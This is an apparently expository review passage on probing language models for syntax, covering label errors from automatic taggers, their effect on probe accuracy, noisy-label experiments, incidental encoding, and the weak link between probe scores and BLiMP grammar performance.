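Researchers still use automatic labels for syntax. Agarwal and colleagues did so in their 2025 study, which compared probing results for 32 models with the models' performance on tests of grammar. They trained their probes on text from the Penn Treebank but took the dependency trees from Stanza, a toolkit that tags and parses text using the Universal Dependencies scheme. The treebank's own trees divide sentences into phrases, so using them would have required converting them to dependencies.

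Stanza also supplied the trees for the grammar tests, which come from a collection called BLiMP. Each test pairs a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one that differs only slightly, such as "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina" and the same sentence with *aggravates*. For some tests, Agarwal and colleagues checked whether the probe had found the edge that mattered most, which in this example is the edge between *prints* and *aggravate*. They left out sentences in which Stanza's tree had no edge between the subject and the verb that agrees with it.

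No accuracy is reported for Stanza's trees on either set of sentences. Stanza probably does well on ordinary news text, but BLiMP's sentences are generated from templates and are often odd, so they may be harder to parse. When a probe disagrees with Stanza about such a sentence, the disagreement counts as the probe's error, even if Stanza is wrong.

*Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026) checked Stanza more closely, after using it to describe the grammar of words that a probe had picked out. An audit of Stanza's output found nine recurrent types of error, including mistakes about coordination and about participles that modify nouns. The researchers corrected the main ones and discarded cases that were doubtful or needed a human decision. This reduced one dataset by 13 per cent, from 8,015 observations to 6,961, and another by 19 per cent, from 2,921 to 2,353. Some of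 the discarded labels were presumably right, so these percentages are not error rates, but they show how much data a cautious researcher may be unwilling to trust.

*CAIT* (2026) describes systematic errors in Stanza's parses of conversations between children and adults and attributes these errors to training on written text. A parser trained on such conversations was more accurate on several dependency types.

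### Current taggers and unfamiliar text

On text similar to their training data, taggers remain at roughly the level that Manning described. In the GitHub discussion *'POS tagging' output is not correct*, Aditya complained that the English models of spaCy, a language-processing library, tagged words such as *Water*, *Research* and even lower-case *oil* as proper nouns. Someone replied that the tagger was more than 97 per cent accurate on OntoNotes 5.0, a corpus that includes much of the Penn Treebank's news text. Both can be true, because a tagger with high average accuracy may still do badly on a particular kind of text. Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues point out that tagging accuracy is unusually high in English.

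Taggers can be much less accurate on unfamiliar text. *A Reproducible Universal Dependencies-Style Pipeline for Katharevousa Greek Parliamentary Text* (2026) tests existing tools on a formal variety of Greek. spaCy's Greek model tagged 67 per cent of words correctly and Stanza's 61 per cent. Training Stanza on the parliamentary text raised its accuracy to 77 per cent. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), two of Stanza's Latin models reached 85 per cent on medieval inventories, which contain technical terms, local words and variable spellings that the models had not learned.

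Language models can also tag text by following written instructions, and they seem to tag unfamiliar writing more accurately than conventional taggers do. On the eighteenth-century letters that Tichý and colleagues studied, the best model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, reached about 97 per cent accuracy with a scheme of 139 tags. An earlier study of the same letters reported 94.3 per cent for CLAWS, a conventional tagger. The gap was widest on a letter by a poor woman with very nonstandard spelling, where the best model scored 96.3 per cent and CLAWS 77.4 per cent.

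Performance was weaker on rare tags than these averages suggest, and this lowered the best macro F1 on the letters to about 87 per cent. Punctuation also makes the task look easier, because the correct tag for a punctuation mark is usually the mark itself.

Language models don't always beat a specialised tagger. *Arabic Morphosyntactic Tagging and Dependency Parsing with Large Language Models* (2026) reports these accuracies for part of speech on the Penn Arabic Treebank:

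| Tagger | No examples | Ten examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 71.2% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3 | 81.4% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1% | 96.7% |
| Gemini 3 | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| CAMeL Tools (specialised tagger) | 98.8% | |

When GPT-5.2 was given ten examples, the share of words for which it got every grammatical feature right rose from 39.7 to 86.2 per cent. Ten examples can hardly have taught it much Arabic, so they more likely showed it how this treebank applies its labels. If so, many of its apparent errors without examples came from not knowing the treebank's conventions.

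*Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* (2026) makes a similar observation about English. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, matched about 90 per cent of the tags in 25 sentences from Universal Dependencies, and many of its "errors" were arguably correct tags that broke a convention of the treebank. The paper concludes that language models with good instructions are "effectively flawless" at tagging, but 25 sentences are far too few to establish that.

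Because human labels can also be wrong, Tichý and colleagues suggest interpreting accuracy as agreement between annotators. In another of their tasks, models classified 318 clauses built around an *-ing* verb. The best run differed from the human labels on 6 clauses, while the researchers found 2 wrong labels and 15 potentially ambiguous ones in the same set. With so few disagreements, a higher score no longer shows that a model's analysis is better.

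## How do label errors change a probe's score?

Label errors can raise or lower a probe's score. Where a treebank's tag is wrong, a probe loses credit for outputting the correct tag and gains credit for repeating the mistake. If 3 per cent of the tags are wrong, probes therefore won't necessarily all score about 3 points too low. A uniform drop would do little harm, because researchers mostly compare probes with one another, but label errors can affect two probes differently and make the worse one look better.

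### True and observed accuracy

Padró and Màrquez (1998), in *On the Evaluation and Comparison of Taggers*, worked out how a tagger's true accuracy relates to the accuracy that researchers observe on an imperfect treebank. Their result also applies to part-of-speech probes, since such a probe is a tagger that reads a model's vectors. It involves four quantities:

- C is the share of test words whose label is wrong.
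- t is the probe's accuracy on correctly labelled words.
- u is the probe's accuracy on mislabelled words, judged against the correct tag.
- p is the probability that the probe repeats the label's error, given that it gets a mislabelled word wrong.

Every test word then falls into one of five groups:

| Treebank's label | Probe's tag | Share of all words | Evaluation counts it as |
|---|---|---|---|
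| Right | Right | (1 − C)t | Right |
| Right | Wrong | (1 − C)(1 − t) | Wrong |
| Wrong | Right | Cu | Wrong |
| Wrong | The same wrong tag | C(1 − u)p | Right |
| Wrong | A different wrong tag | C(1 − u)(1 − p) | Wrong |

True accuracy is the sum of the groups in which the probe's tag is right, while observed accuracy is the sum of the groups in which its tag matches the label.

true accuracy = (1 − C)t + Cu

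observed accuracy = (1 − C)t + C(1 − u)p

The difference between them is

observed − true = C[(1 − u)p − u]

Here u is the share of mislabelled words on which the probe outputs the correct tag, and (1 − u)p is the share on which it repeats the error. So a score is too high if the probe repeats label errors more often than it corrects them, and too low if it repeats them less often.

The equations assume that every word has one correct tag. But the part of speech of a word like *worth* is unsettled, so its tag can be correct only under some convention.

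Researchers know the score and may have an estimate of C, but they rarely know t, u or p, so they can only put limits on the true accuracy. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe on ELMo matched 97.2 per cent of the Penn Treebank's tags, and an early estimate put the treebank's error rate at about 3 per cent. If the probe repeated every error, 3 points of its score came from wrong tags, and its true accuracy was 94.2 per cent. At the other extreme, the probe matched every correct tag, which accounts for 97 points, and repeated errors account for the other 0.2. If it was also right on the remaining 2.8 per cent of words, where the treebank was wrong, its true accuracy was 99.8 per cent.

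Both extremes are unlikely. As Padró and Màrquez point out, a tagger would hardly get every mislabelled word wrong. By the same arithmetic, a probe that never repeated a label error could score at most 1 − C, which is 97 per cent here. If the 3 per cent estimate is right, the ELMo probe must have repeated at least one in fifteen of the treebank's errors. But the estimate is rough, and if 2.8 per cent or fewer of the tags were wrong, the probe could have reached its score without repeating any of them.

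The test is more revealing for SentEval's parser-made labels. Conneau and colleagues' classifier matched 95.1 per cent of the subject-number labels, but the hand check found only 88 per cent of those labels correct. The classifier must therefore have repeated at least about 59 per cent of the parser's mistakes (7.1 of the 12 percentage points of error). The hand check covered only 200 sentences, so the parser's error rate could be as low as 7.5 per cent, but even then the classifier must have repeated at least about a third of the mistakes.

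### How the worse probe can score higher

Suppose 5 per cent of the test labels are wrong and two probes are both 97 per cent accurate on the correctly labelled words. Probe A is equally accurate on the mislabelled words (u = 97 per cent), and when it gets one wrong, its answer matches the incorrect label half the time (p = 0.5). Probe B has learned to reproduce the errors of the tagger that produced the labels. It gets only 20 per cent of the mislabelled words right (u = 20 per cent) and gives the tagger's incorrect label for all the others (p = 1).

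| Share of all words | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|
| Label right, probe right | 92.15% | 92.15% |
| Label right, probe wrong | 2.85% | 2.85% |
| Label wrong, probe right | 4.85% | 1.00% |
| Label wrong, probe repeats the error | 0.075% | 4.00% |
| Label wrong, probe makes a different error | 0.075% | 0% |
| **Observed accuracy** | **92.2%** | **96.2%** |
| **True accuracy** | **97.0%** | **93.2%** |

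Probe A is almost 4 points more accurate than probe B but scores almost 4 points lower.

Ordinary significance tests don't guard against this. Padró and Màrquez compared two of their own taggers, which scored 91.35 and 92.82 per cent on words that can take more than one tag. The second was better by the usual 95 per cent confidence intervals. They then assumed that 3 per cent of the labels were wrong and limited u and p to values they thought reasonable. The first tagger's true accuracy could then be anywhere from about 90.8 to 94.0 per cent, and the second's from about 92.2 to 95.6. Since these ranges overlap, the second tagger might only have been better at matching the treebank's errors.

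In *An Investigation into Improving Part-of-Speech Tagging*, Dickinson (2006) modified TnT, a tagger that chooses tags from the statistics of words and short tag sequences. The modified version split some tags according to which other tag a word is often confused with. For example, *away* can be an adverb or a particle, and *aboard* can be an adverb or a preposition, so the two words got different adverb tags during training. On about 132,000 words of the Penn Treebank, the modified tagger scored 96.66 per cent and the original scored 96.48 per cent.

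Dickinson then took 100 words from each tagger's disagreements with the treebank, removed the existing tags, and chose the correct tag for each word using only the annotation manual.

| | Original tagger | Modified tagger |
|---|---|---|
| Observed accuracy | 96.48% | 96.66% |
| Sampled disagreements where the treebank was wrong and the tagger right | 36 | 20 |
| Sampled disagreements where both tags were acceptable | 7 | 9 |
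| Estimated accuracy after the hand check | up to 97.99% | up to 97.63% |

The estimates are upper limits because they still credit a tagger for repeating the treebank's errors. Both taggers are scored against the same treebank, with the same errors, so the one that corrected fewer probably repeated more. Dickinson allows for this by counting each corrected error twice, once because the tagger got the word right and once because it didn't gain credit by repeating the error. Applying this method to the figures in the table widens the original tagger's lead from 0.36 to about 0.9 points.

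With only 100 words per tagger, the lead of 0.36 points has a standard error of about 0.23, so the reversal is likely but not certain. A plausible explanation is that the finer tags let the modified tagger learn more of the treebank's inconsistencies. When Dickinson applied an earlier version of the method to its own training text, it reproduced 98.49 per cent of the tags, compared with 97.37 per cent for the original tagger.

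### Why a probe can learn a tagger's mistakes

Errors in the test labels change the score a probe gets for the same predictions, while errors in the training labels change the probe itself. Both effects depend on whether the errors are random or systematic.

| | Random errors | Systematic errors |
|---|---|---|
| In the training labels | The probe may overfit, but it finds no pattern that holds in new text | The probe can learn the errors along with the grammar |
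| In the test labels | All scores fall by similar amounts | Probes that share the errors gain, and probes that don't share them lose |

Random errors in the test labels cause the least trouble when comparing probes. If 5 per cent of the labels are randomly wrong and there are 17 tags, probes with true accuracies of 97 and 95 per cent should score about 92.2 and 90.3 per cent, which is too low for both but keeps them in the right order.

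Systematic errors are harder to deal with because a probe can learn them in the same way that it learns grammar. A tagger computes its tags from the text, so its mistakes also depend on the text. Suppose a tagger labels every name ending in *-s* as plural. If the model's vectors show whether a word is a name and whether it ends in *-s*, the probe can combine these cues and give *Justus* the same wrong label. Nothing in the probe's training data distinguishes this mistaken rule from the correct rule for *dogs*.

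For linear probes, Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, describe exactly which errors a probe will pick up. They write the labels as f + e, where f is the correct answer and e is the error. A linear learner T trained on these labels produces

T(f + e) = Tf + Te

So the effect of the errors is simply added to what the learner would have learned from correct labels. For a least-squares probe with unlimited data, Te is the part of the error that some linear function of the vectors can reproduce. The probe takes on all of this part and filters out the rest. Its average squared error is

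A + ‖Te‖²

where A is the squared error of the same probe trained on correct labels.

The harm done by label errors depends on how much of the error the learner can represent, not just on the error rate. In an example from Li and Cai, two sets of labels both have an average squared error of 5, but the learner's own error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. Most part-of-speech probes minimise cross-entropy, for which label error doesn't separate so neatly into a part the probe can represent and a part it can't, but the same reasoning should roughly hold.

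Automatic labels can distort comparisons between representations. Conventional taggers rely on cues such as spelling and neighbouring words. A layer that preserves these cues well makes it easier for a probe to imitate the tagger, including its mistakes, so the layer may score higher without representing grammar any better.

### Experiments with wrong labels

Classifiers often perform well despite random errors in their training labels. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), researchers fine-tuned three language models to classify reviews as positive or negative after randomly reversing some of the training labels.

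| Model | No labels reversed | 20% reversed | 30% reversed | 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |

No model lost more than 4 points when 20 per cent of the labels were reversed, which is a far higher error rate than any estimate for the Penn Treebank. Most of the large losses came when 40 per cent were reversed.

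Label errors can lower a probe's score more than this if it has little training data. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, trained linear probes on frozen vectors from image models, using 5,000 pictures in ten classes. With EfficientNet-B0, accuracy on correctly labelled test pictures fell from 88.8 to 68.3 per cent when 20 per cent of the training labels were wrong. A stronger penalty on large weights brought accuracy back to 87.4 per cent, so most of the loss came from overfitting. But Wang and Zhang chose the strength of the penalty using 1,000 correctly labelled pictures, which a researcher with only automatic labels wouldn't have.

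The probes on images used vectors of 1,280 numbers each, so with only 5,000 examples they could easily fit random label errors. Hewitt and Liang used vectors of similar length but had 39,832 sentences, so random errors should affect their probes much less. A probe trained on a few hundred sentences could be as vulnerable as the image probes.

Real label errors do more damage than random ones at the same rate. *AlleNoise* (Rączkowska, Osowska-Kurczab and colleagues, 2024) used 502,310 product titles from an online marketplace, 15 per cent of them listed in the wrong category. Experts supplied the correct categories. The researchers trained a text classifier on the original listings, then on versions with the real errors replaced by artificial ones at the same rate. They also measured the share of mislabelled products, unseen in training, for which the classifier repeated the error. This share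 is (1 − u)p in the equations.

| Errors in 15% of the training labels | Accuracy on correct test labels | Errors repeated on unseen products |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 74.85% | – |
| A random category | 71.97% | Almost none |
| A category that the classifier often confuses with the right one | 70.75% | 2–8% |
| The real errors | 63.71% | Up to 70% |

If 15 per cent of the test labels had contained the same real errors, repeating 70 per cent of them would have wrongly added 10.5 points to the probe's score. The artificial errors in the third row are meant to be realistic, since they involve categories that are easy to confuse. But they don't depend on the individual product, whereas people put particular products in the wrong category for reasons that tend to recur.

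The closest experiment to part-of-speech probing is by Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*. They fine-tuned the language model DeBERTa to tag tweets, using a corpus tagged by both experts and crowd workers. They replaced up to about 20 per cent of the expert tags with wrong ones, then tested each model on labels with the same kind of error and on the expert tags. With random errors, accuracy on the expert tags stayed high. When the errors came from the crowd's majority vote, accuracy on the expert tags fell steadily as the errors increased, while accuracy on the erroneous labels appeared to rise. A researcher with only the erroneous labels would have concluded that the models were improving.

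*Working with Label Errors in NLP* (2022), a summary of the same work, reports that models learned patterns of human error from training data with only 5 to 15 per cent of the labels wrong. In one example, a crowd worker confused the noun *advice* with the verb *advise*.

Stopping training early helps only with some label errors. In *NoiseBench* (2024), models trained to find names in text learned the general patterns first and began to memorise simulated errors much later, but they picked up real errors immediately. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) had a better result: a strong image-style network trained on a weaker network's labels made almost no errors on test data. When training continued until the strong network reproduced every label, its error rate rose almost to the weaker network's. Stopping early seems to work when the labeller's mistakes are harder to learn than the task, which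 may not be true when the mistakes come from a rule like "names in *-s* are plural".

Most of the language experiments trained the whole model, whereas a linear probe has far fewer weights with which to learn label errors. But a probe may not need many weights to learn systematic errors. On SentEval's subject-number task, a classifier trained on sentence vectors repeated most of a parser's mistakes. The encoder that produced those vectors had learned from the same parser, which probably made the mistakes easier to repeat.

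### Test labels that favour one tagger

When people correct a tagger's output, they remove many mistakes, but the corrected labels can still be biased towards that tagger. For *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016), Berzak, Huang and colleagues made three sets of labels for 360 sentences from learners' essays. For the first set, one person tagged each sentence from scratch and another reviewed the result. For the second and third, people reviewed the output of the Turbo tagger and the Stanford tagger, respectively. The reviewers didn't know whether the tags came from a person or a program.

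| Test labels | Turbo tagger's accuracy | Stanford tagger's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A person's tags, reviewed | 95.32% | 95.59% |
| Turbo's tags, reviewed | 97.62% | 96.64% |
| Stanford's tags, reviewed | 96.43% | 97.76% |

The Turbo and Stanford taggers scored about the same on the human labels, but each led on labels that began as its own output, Turbo by 1.0 points and Stanford by 1.3. Each also scored about a point higher on labels that began as the other's output than on the human labels. The same could happen to a probe that has learned from one of these taggers.

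Some of the extra credit was deserved. Berzak and colleagues asked another annotator to choose between the human tag and a tag that a reviewer had approved. When only the Turbo tagger had produced the approved tag, the annotator preferred the human one 85 per cent of the time, which suggests that the reviewer had missed a mistake. That figure fell to 52 per cent when both taggers had produced the approved tag. Many of the taggers' shared choices were evidently as defensible as the human ones.

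*Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (2023) tested the same practice on the Prague Dependency Treebank and found that starting from an accurate parser's output improved both the speed and the quality of annotation. This is compatible with the bias that Berzak and colleagues found, because correcting a parser's output can reduce the number of errors while making the remaining ones more like the parser's.

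The problem also arises when people review a language model's suggestions. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), GPT-4 had an average F1 of 0.47 against labels from people who worked without suggestions. Its performance looked significantly better against labels from people who had reviewed a model's suggestions, even though each label needed the support of three of five annotators.

### Consequences for selectivity and for comparing layers

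Two consequences for probing follow from Padró and Màrquez's equations. They are derivations, not experimental results.

Control tasks contain no label errors, because their labels are random by design and whatever label a word receives is the correct one. Selectivity, the real task's accuracy minus the control task's, therefore keeps all the distortion that label errors cause in the real task's accuracy. For the linear probe on ELMo, which has a control accuracy of 71.2, a true accuracy between 94.2 and 99.8 gives a selectivity between 23.0 and 28.6 instead of exactly 26.0. This uncertainty is too small to affect the comparison with the MLP probe, whose selectivity was only 4.5. It matters more for dependency edges, where the selectivities of Hewitt and Liang's probes differed by only a few points.

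A probe's capacity to memorise may also help it repeat label errors. If a treebank always gives a certain word the wrong tag, that tag is much like a label in a control task, because the probe can learn it only by recognising the word. A probe with high control accuracy is good at this, so part of its advantage on the real task could come from memorised errors.

Label errors may also account for small differences between layers. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe scored 97.2 on ELMo's first layer and 96.6 on its second. Suppose both layers' probes have the same true accuracy and 3 per cent of the labels are wrong. If the first-layer probe repeated half of the errors and corrected the other half, while the second-layer probe repeated 40 per cent and corrected 60 per cent, the first would score 0.6 points higher, which is the entire gap. This pattern is plausible because word identity is easier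 to read from the first layer and some errors recur with particular words.

The gap may still be real. If C per cent of the labels are wrong, a probe's score can be at most C points too high or too low, so label errors can shift the difference between two probes by at most 2C points. Label errors alone can't explain a gap larger than that. With 3 per cent of labels wrong, the limit is 6 points. For SentEval's subject-number labels, it could be as much as 24, but the shift would be that large only if one probe repeated every error and the other corrected every error.

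The uncertainty reported for a probe's results may not account for label errors. *Emergent Hierarchical Structure in Large Language Models* (2025) uses probes to find boundaries between groups of layers, with part-of-speech and dependency labels from spaCy. It gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for each boundary, based on resampling. Some intervals for Qwen1.5-14B have almost no width, but even these don't account for spaCy's systematic errors, because resampling doesn't remove them.

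### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to check disagreements by hand, as Dickinson did. To compare two probes, a researcher needs to check only the words they tag differently, because words they tag the same way add equally to both true accuracies. If the probes differ on 2 per cent of 50,000 test words, the researcher has 1,000 words to check. The person checking should not see which tag came from which probe or from the treebank. This can show which probe is better, but not how accurate either one is, since both may repeat the same errors.

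It takes less work to start by checking the labels to which a trained model gives the lowest probability. Chong and colleagues found that this works well for random errors, which stand out. Errors that people actually make are harder to find this way, because a model often gives them nearly as high a probability as correct labels. A probe is also more likely to learn these errors than random ones.

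Checking the development set also matters, because researchers use it to choose a probe's settings. Chong and colleagues chose among 25 classifiers of film reviews using a development set with 5 per cent of its labels wrong. They picked a classifier with a true accuracy of 94.2 per cent, which was the tenth best. After correcting the most suspicious labels, they picked one with 95.1 per cent. With fully correct labels, they would have picked the best, with 95.8 per cent. A researcher who uses a development set with label errors to choose which layer to probe also risks missing the best one.

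Correcting only the training labels may do little for the score. Dickinson used a program to change 3,533 training tags and retrained the original tagger, but its score fell slightly, from 96.48 to 96.46 per cent. The retrained tagger tagged more of the treebank's prepositions as adverbs. Some of these changes may have been improvements, because the treebank often wrongly tags *about* as a preposition. In the hand check, the retrained tagger scored at most 97.70 per cent, lower than before retraining. But this is a poor test of what good corrections would do, because only about 74 per cent of the program's changes were right.

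Rączkowska and colleagues tested several training methods designed for noisy labels. The best raised accuracy by about 1.3 points when the errors were artificial, but none meaningfully improved it on the sellers' real errors.

Another remedy is to take the test labels from a source independent of the training labels. Training then doesn't teach the probe to repeat the errors in the test set, so u should be close to t, as for probe A. The probe's score will still be too low if the test labels contain errors, but comparisons between probes should be fairer. *Knowing Before Saying* (2025) used this approach with probes that predict whether a language model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to the right answer. GPT-4o mini labelled the training and development data, and paid graduate students labelled 1,000 test examples. The labels from the two sources matched on 90.9 to 94.8 per cent of the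 examples, depending on the dataset.

Students labelled the test data for only one of the two models studied, and GPT-4o mini supplied all the labels for the other. With a test set of 1,000 examples, an accuracy of 95 per cent has a standard error of about 0.7 points, which is larger than the gap between ELMo's two layers. Two sources of part-of-speech tags may also follow different conventions, and those differences would look like errors by the probe. Collecting more unlabelled text is no substitute for labelled test data. Li and Cai prove this with two cases in which the unlabelled evidence is identical but the better source of training labels is different.

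Researchers can also report accuracy on ambiguous words separately. Padró and Màrquez's better tagger led by 0.5 points over all words and by 1.5 points on ambiguous ones, because the easy words no longer diluted the difference. Separate reporting requires only a list of each word's possible tags, but it doesn't reduce label error. Their figures imply that about 36 per cent of the words were ambiguous. If all the wrong labels fall on these words, an overall label error rate of 3 per cent becomes about 8 per cent on ambiguous words, so the uncertainty grows by the same factor as the lead.

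Researchers can avoid almost all label errors by constructing text whose tags they already know. Bondielli and colleagues did this for Llama-3-8B, using 160 nouns and 20 verbs in sentences such as "There is a dog" and "I walk". They checked whether features that their probes associated with nouns and verbs were also active in these sentences. The tags are indisputable only because the sentences are so simple. They include few of the distinctions that are hard to label in real text, such as the one between participles and adjectives.

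In *Transparency at the Source*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) built an artificial language on a much larger scale. They took 500,000 automatically parsed sentences from books and derived a grammar with 2.5 million rules, each with a probability. A program generates a sentence by applying rules until only words remain, and the last rule applied before each word gives that word's tag. They generated 7.5 million sentences and trained a small eight-layer version of DeBERTa on them.

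They then trained probes to predict the tags, with no word appearing in both the training and test data. Accuracy was about 90 per cent from around the third layer upwards. Label error can't explain the remaining 10 per cent, although it might in a treebank. But the 90 per cent isn't comparable with 97 per cent on the Penn Treebank, because the probes had to tag words they had never seen in training.

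The main drawback is that the results concern an artificial language and a model trained specially for it. The generated sentences also lack many of the clues in real text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the words it predicts, so lower is better. A DeBERTa model trained on the original sentences had a perplexity of 41.1, compared with 71.1 for the one trained on generated sentences, even though the first model had far fewer sentences to learn from. A reader also may not be able to recover the tag the program used, because some sentences have more than one possible analysis under the grammar, and Jumelet and Zuidema counted only the one that had produced the sentence.

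The grammar also comes from the output of the Stanford Parser, which makes mistakes. If the parser often tagged singular names ending in *-s* as plural, the grammar would generate them as plural nouns. The plural tag would be correct in the artificial language, but a probe that learned it would mislabel those names in English.

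## Do models encode features that they do not need?

Even when the labels are correct and a probe reads tense from a model's vectors, the model may not need tense. Incidental encoding occurs when a representation contains information that the model's task does not require. Many researchers have used probes to infer what models rely on, so Ravichander and colleagues tested that inference. They trained models on data in which a property could not help, then checked whether probes still found it.

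### Training on sentences with one tense

The task was natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Ravichander and colleagues began with MultiNLI, which has 392,702 training pairs, and kept only the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense was then the same for every answer, so it couldn't help a model choose. They built a second dataset with only singular subjects and a third with only singular objects. The parser that selected the sentences makes mistakes, so the datasets probably contain a few exceptions. For comparison, they trained identical models on equally large samples of ordinary pairs.

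The models were small networks that compress each sentence into one vector. The table gives results for a network that averages the outputs of a bidirectional LSTM. The probes were MLPs with 200 hidden units, and their training and test data contained different key words, such as main verbs, so memorising those words could not help. Random guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Word vectors at the start | Training data | Tense | Subject number | Object number |
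|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Ordinary | 82.9 | 79.5 | 76.1 |
| Pretrained | Property constant | 82.8 | 78.8 | 75.5 |
| Random | Ordinary | 63.8 | 68.5 | 63.9 |
| Random | Property constant | 63.1 | 69.1 | 63.8 |

With pretrained word vectors, holding the property constant in the training data lowered probing accuracy by an average of 0.8 points across four kinds of sentence encoder and three properties, and by 2.6 points at most. Probing accuracy was higher after training on ordinary data in ten of the 12 comparisons, so a property may be slightly easier to decode when the task can use it, but the probes found nearly as much when it could not. The restriction did not make the models worse at the task either. On past-tense test pairs, the network trained only on such pairs got 65.1 per cent of the inferences right, compared with 63.5 per cent for the one trained on ordinary pairs.

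A network trained only on sentences with past-tense main verbs could hardly have learned from them to tell past from present. Most of the information about tense came from GloVe, a set of pretrained word vectors in which *walks* and *walked* already differ. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, probe scores for tense fell by about 19 points. A high probe score may therefore reflect earlier training rather than what the model learned from its task.

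The probes beat guessing even with random word vectors, and again they did almost equally well whether or not the property was constant. A random vector still identifies its word, so a probe could have learned that *was* tends to go with the past tense. The study has no untrained-encoder baseline, which would have shown how much of the score comes from this.

### A letter inserted at random

Real sentences contain so many related cues that it is hard to be sure a property is useless for a task. Ravichander and colleagues therefore invented a task with strings of the letters *a* and *b*. The second string follows from the first if both start with the same letter, so *ab* follows from *a* but *ba* doesn't. They inserted the letter *c* somewhere after the first letter of some strings, trained an LSTM on the task, and then trained a probe to predict whether a string contained *c*.

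| Where *c* appears in the LSTM's training data | Accuracy on the task | Probe's accuracy on *c* |
|---|---|---|
| In a random half of the strings | 100 | 90.3 |
| In first strings that start with *a* | 100 | 93.6 |
| In all strings that start with *a* | 100 | 91.1 |
| In both strings whenever the second follows from the first | 100 | 100 |

Always giving the more common answer would score 50.2 per cent. When *c* appeared at random, and so had no connection with the right answer, the probe still detected it with 90 per cent accuracy. The probe scored even higher when *c* revealed the right answer, but a researcher who saw only the score of 90 per cent could not have known that the letter was useless.

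Spare capacity is a likely reason that the network encodes the letter *c* when it doesn't need to. An LSTM updates a running vector as it reads each letter. This task only requires the vector to carry the first letter to the end of the string, but the vector had 200 numbers. Reading a *c* changes some of them, and because the change doesn't harm the answer, training doesn't remove it. When Ravichander and colleagues varied the vector's size from 10 to 600 numbers, accuracy on the task stayed about the same, but probes detected *c* less well in the smaller vectors. Enlarging the probe did not reliably raise its score.

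They also tried to make the network discard the letter by training it against a second classifier that was trained to detect *c*. That classifier ended up at or below chance, but a new probe still detected randomly placed *c*'s with at least 94 per cent accuracy, so the network had kept the letter in a form that the second classifier could not detect.

Large models use vectors with thousands of numbers, but they also have far more information to encode. Still, *Readout Representation* (2025) reports that inputs to vision and language models can be reconstructed even from heavily perturbed vectors.

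### From small networks to language models

These experiments show that a property can be decodable without being needed, but not that language models don't need grammar. Almost any regularity in text can help predict the next word, including tense, since a past-tense verb is likely after "yesterday she". Ravichander and colleagues also didn't test transformers, the type of network used in BERT and today's large language models.

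Their result is still a warning. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites it in arguing that researchers should link decodable information to later computations or behaviour. The paper also draws a parallel with human vision, where researchers can decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise the object.

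*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) studies a larger language model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, using a linear probe that predicts whether statements are true. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break the model's vectors down into many separate features. They ranked these features by their alignment with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12 per cent. Switching off features that ranked high on both changed up to 27 per cent of the model's answers, compared with 6 per cent for features that ranked high only for alignment with the probe and 1 per cent for random ones. An accurate probe can evidently draw on many features that have little effect on what the model does.

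### Probe scores and grammatical performance in 32 models

If models use the syntactic trees that probes recover, one might expect models with more accurate trees to be better at grammar. Agarwal and colleagues looked for this pattern in 32 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three syntax probes on each model: the structural probe, a variant that can only rotate and rescale the vectors, and a probe that picks out each word's head.

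They measured grammar with BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs covering 13 grammatical phenomena. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. The researchers then fitted the regression

BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × probe score + error

with one data point per model. A model with better vectors in general might do well on both measures, so they added a control probe that has little to do with syntax. For pairs of words with the same part-of-speech tag, it predicts how far apart the two words are in GloVe.

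| Probe | Test | Slope β₁ | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | All of BLiMP | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Rotating variant | All of BLiMP | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head word | All of BLiMP | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |
| Control | All of BLiMP | 0.127 | 0.165 | 0.032 |
| Structural | Anaphor agreement | 0.165 | 0.019 | 0.268 |
| Structural | Subject–verb agreement | −0.108 | 1.000 | 0.007 |
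| Control | Irregular forms | 0.287 | 0.009 | 0.299 |

Adjusted R² is the share of variation in BLiMP accuracy that the probe score explains, reduced to account for the number of predictors, so it can fall slightly below zero. The p-values for individual phenomena include a correction for testing 13 phenomena.

On BLiMP as a whole, models whose trees were 10 points more accurate scored only 1.3 points higher on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Accuracy on the structural probe accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in scores. It predicted scores no better on subject–verb agreement, where a model would seem to need the edge between subject and verb.

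Anaphor agreement ("the girls saw themselves" rather than "the girls saw herself") was the only phenomenon that any syntax probe significantly predicted. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that this result is spurious, because the control probe predicted irregular forms ("she broke the cup" rather than "she broken the cup") just as well. When they trained the control on the layers chosen for the head-word probe, it also significantly predicted overall BLiMP accuracy (p = 0.031), which no syntax probe did, though the effect was tiny.

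The control doesn't explain the anaphor result. It had no relation to anaphor agreement, and the structural probe remained significant (p = 0.040) after the control was added to the regression. But the result is weak evidence that the recovered trees matter, because Agarwal and colleagues tested three probes on 13 phenomena, and the only two successes came from closely related probes on the same phenomenon.

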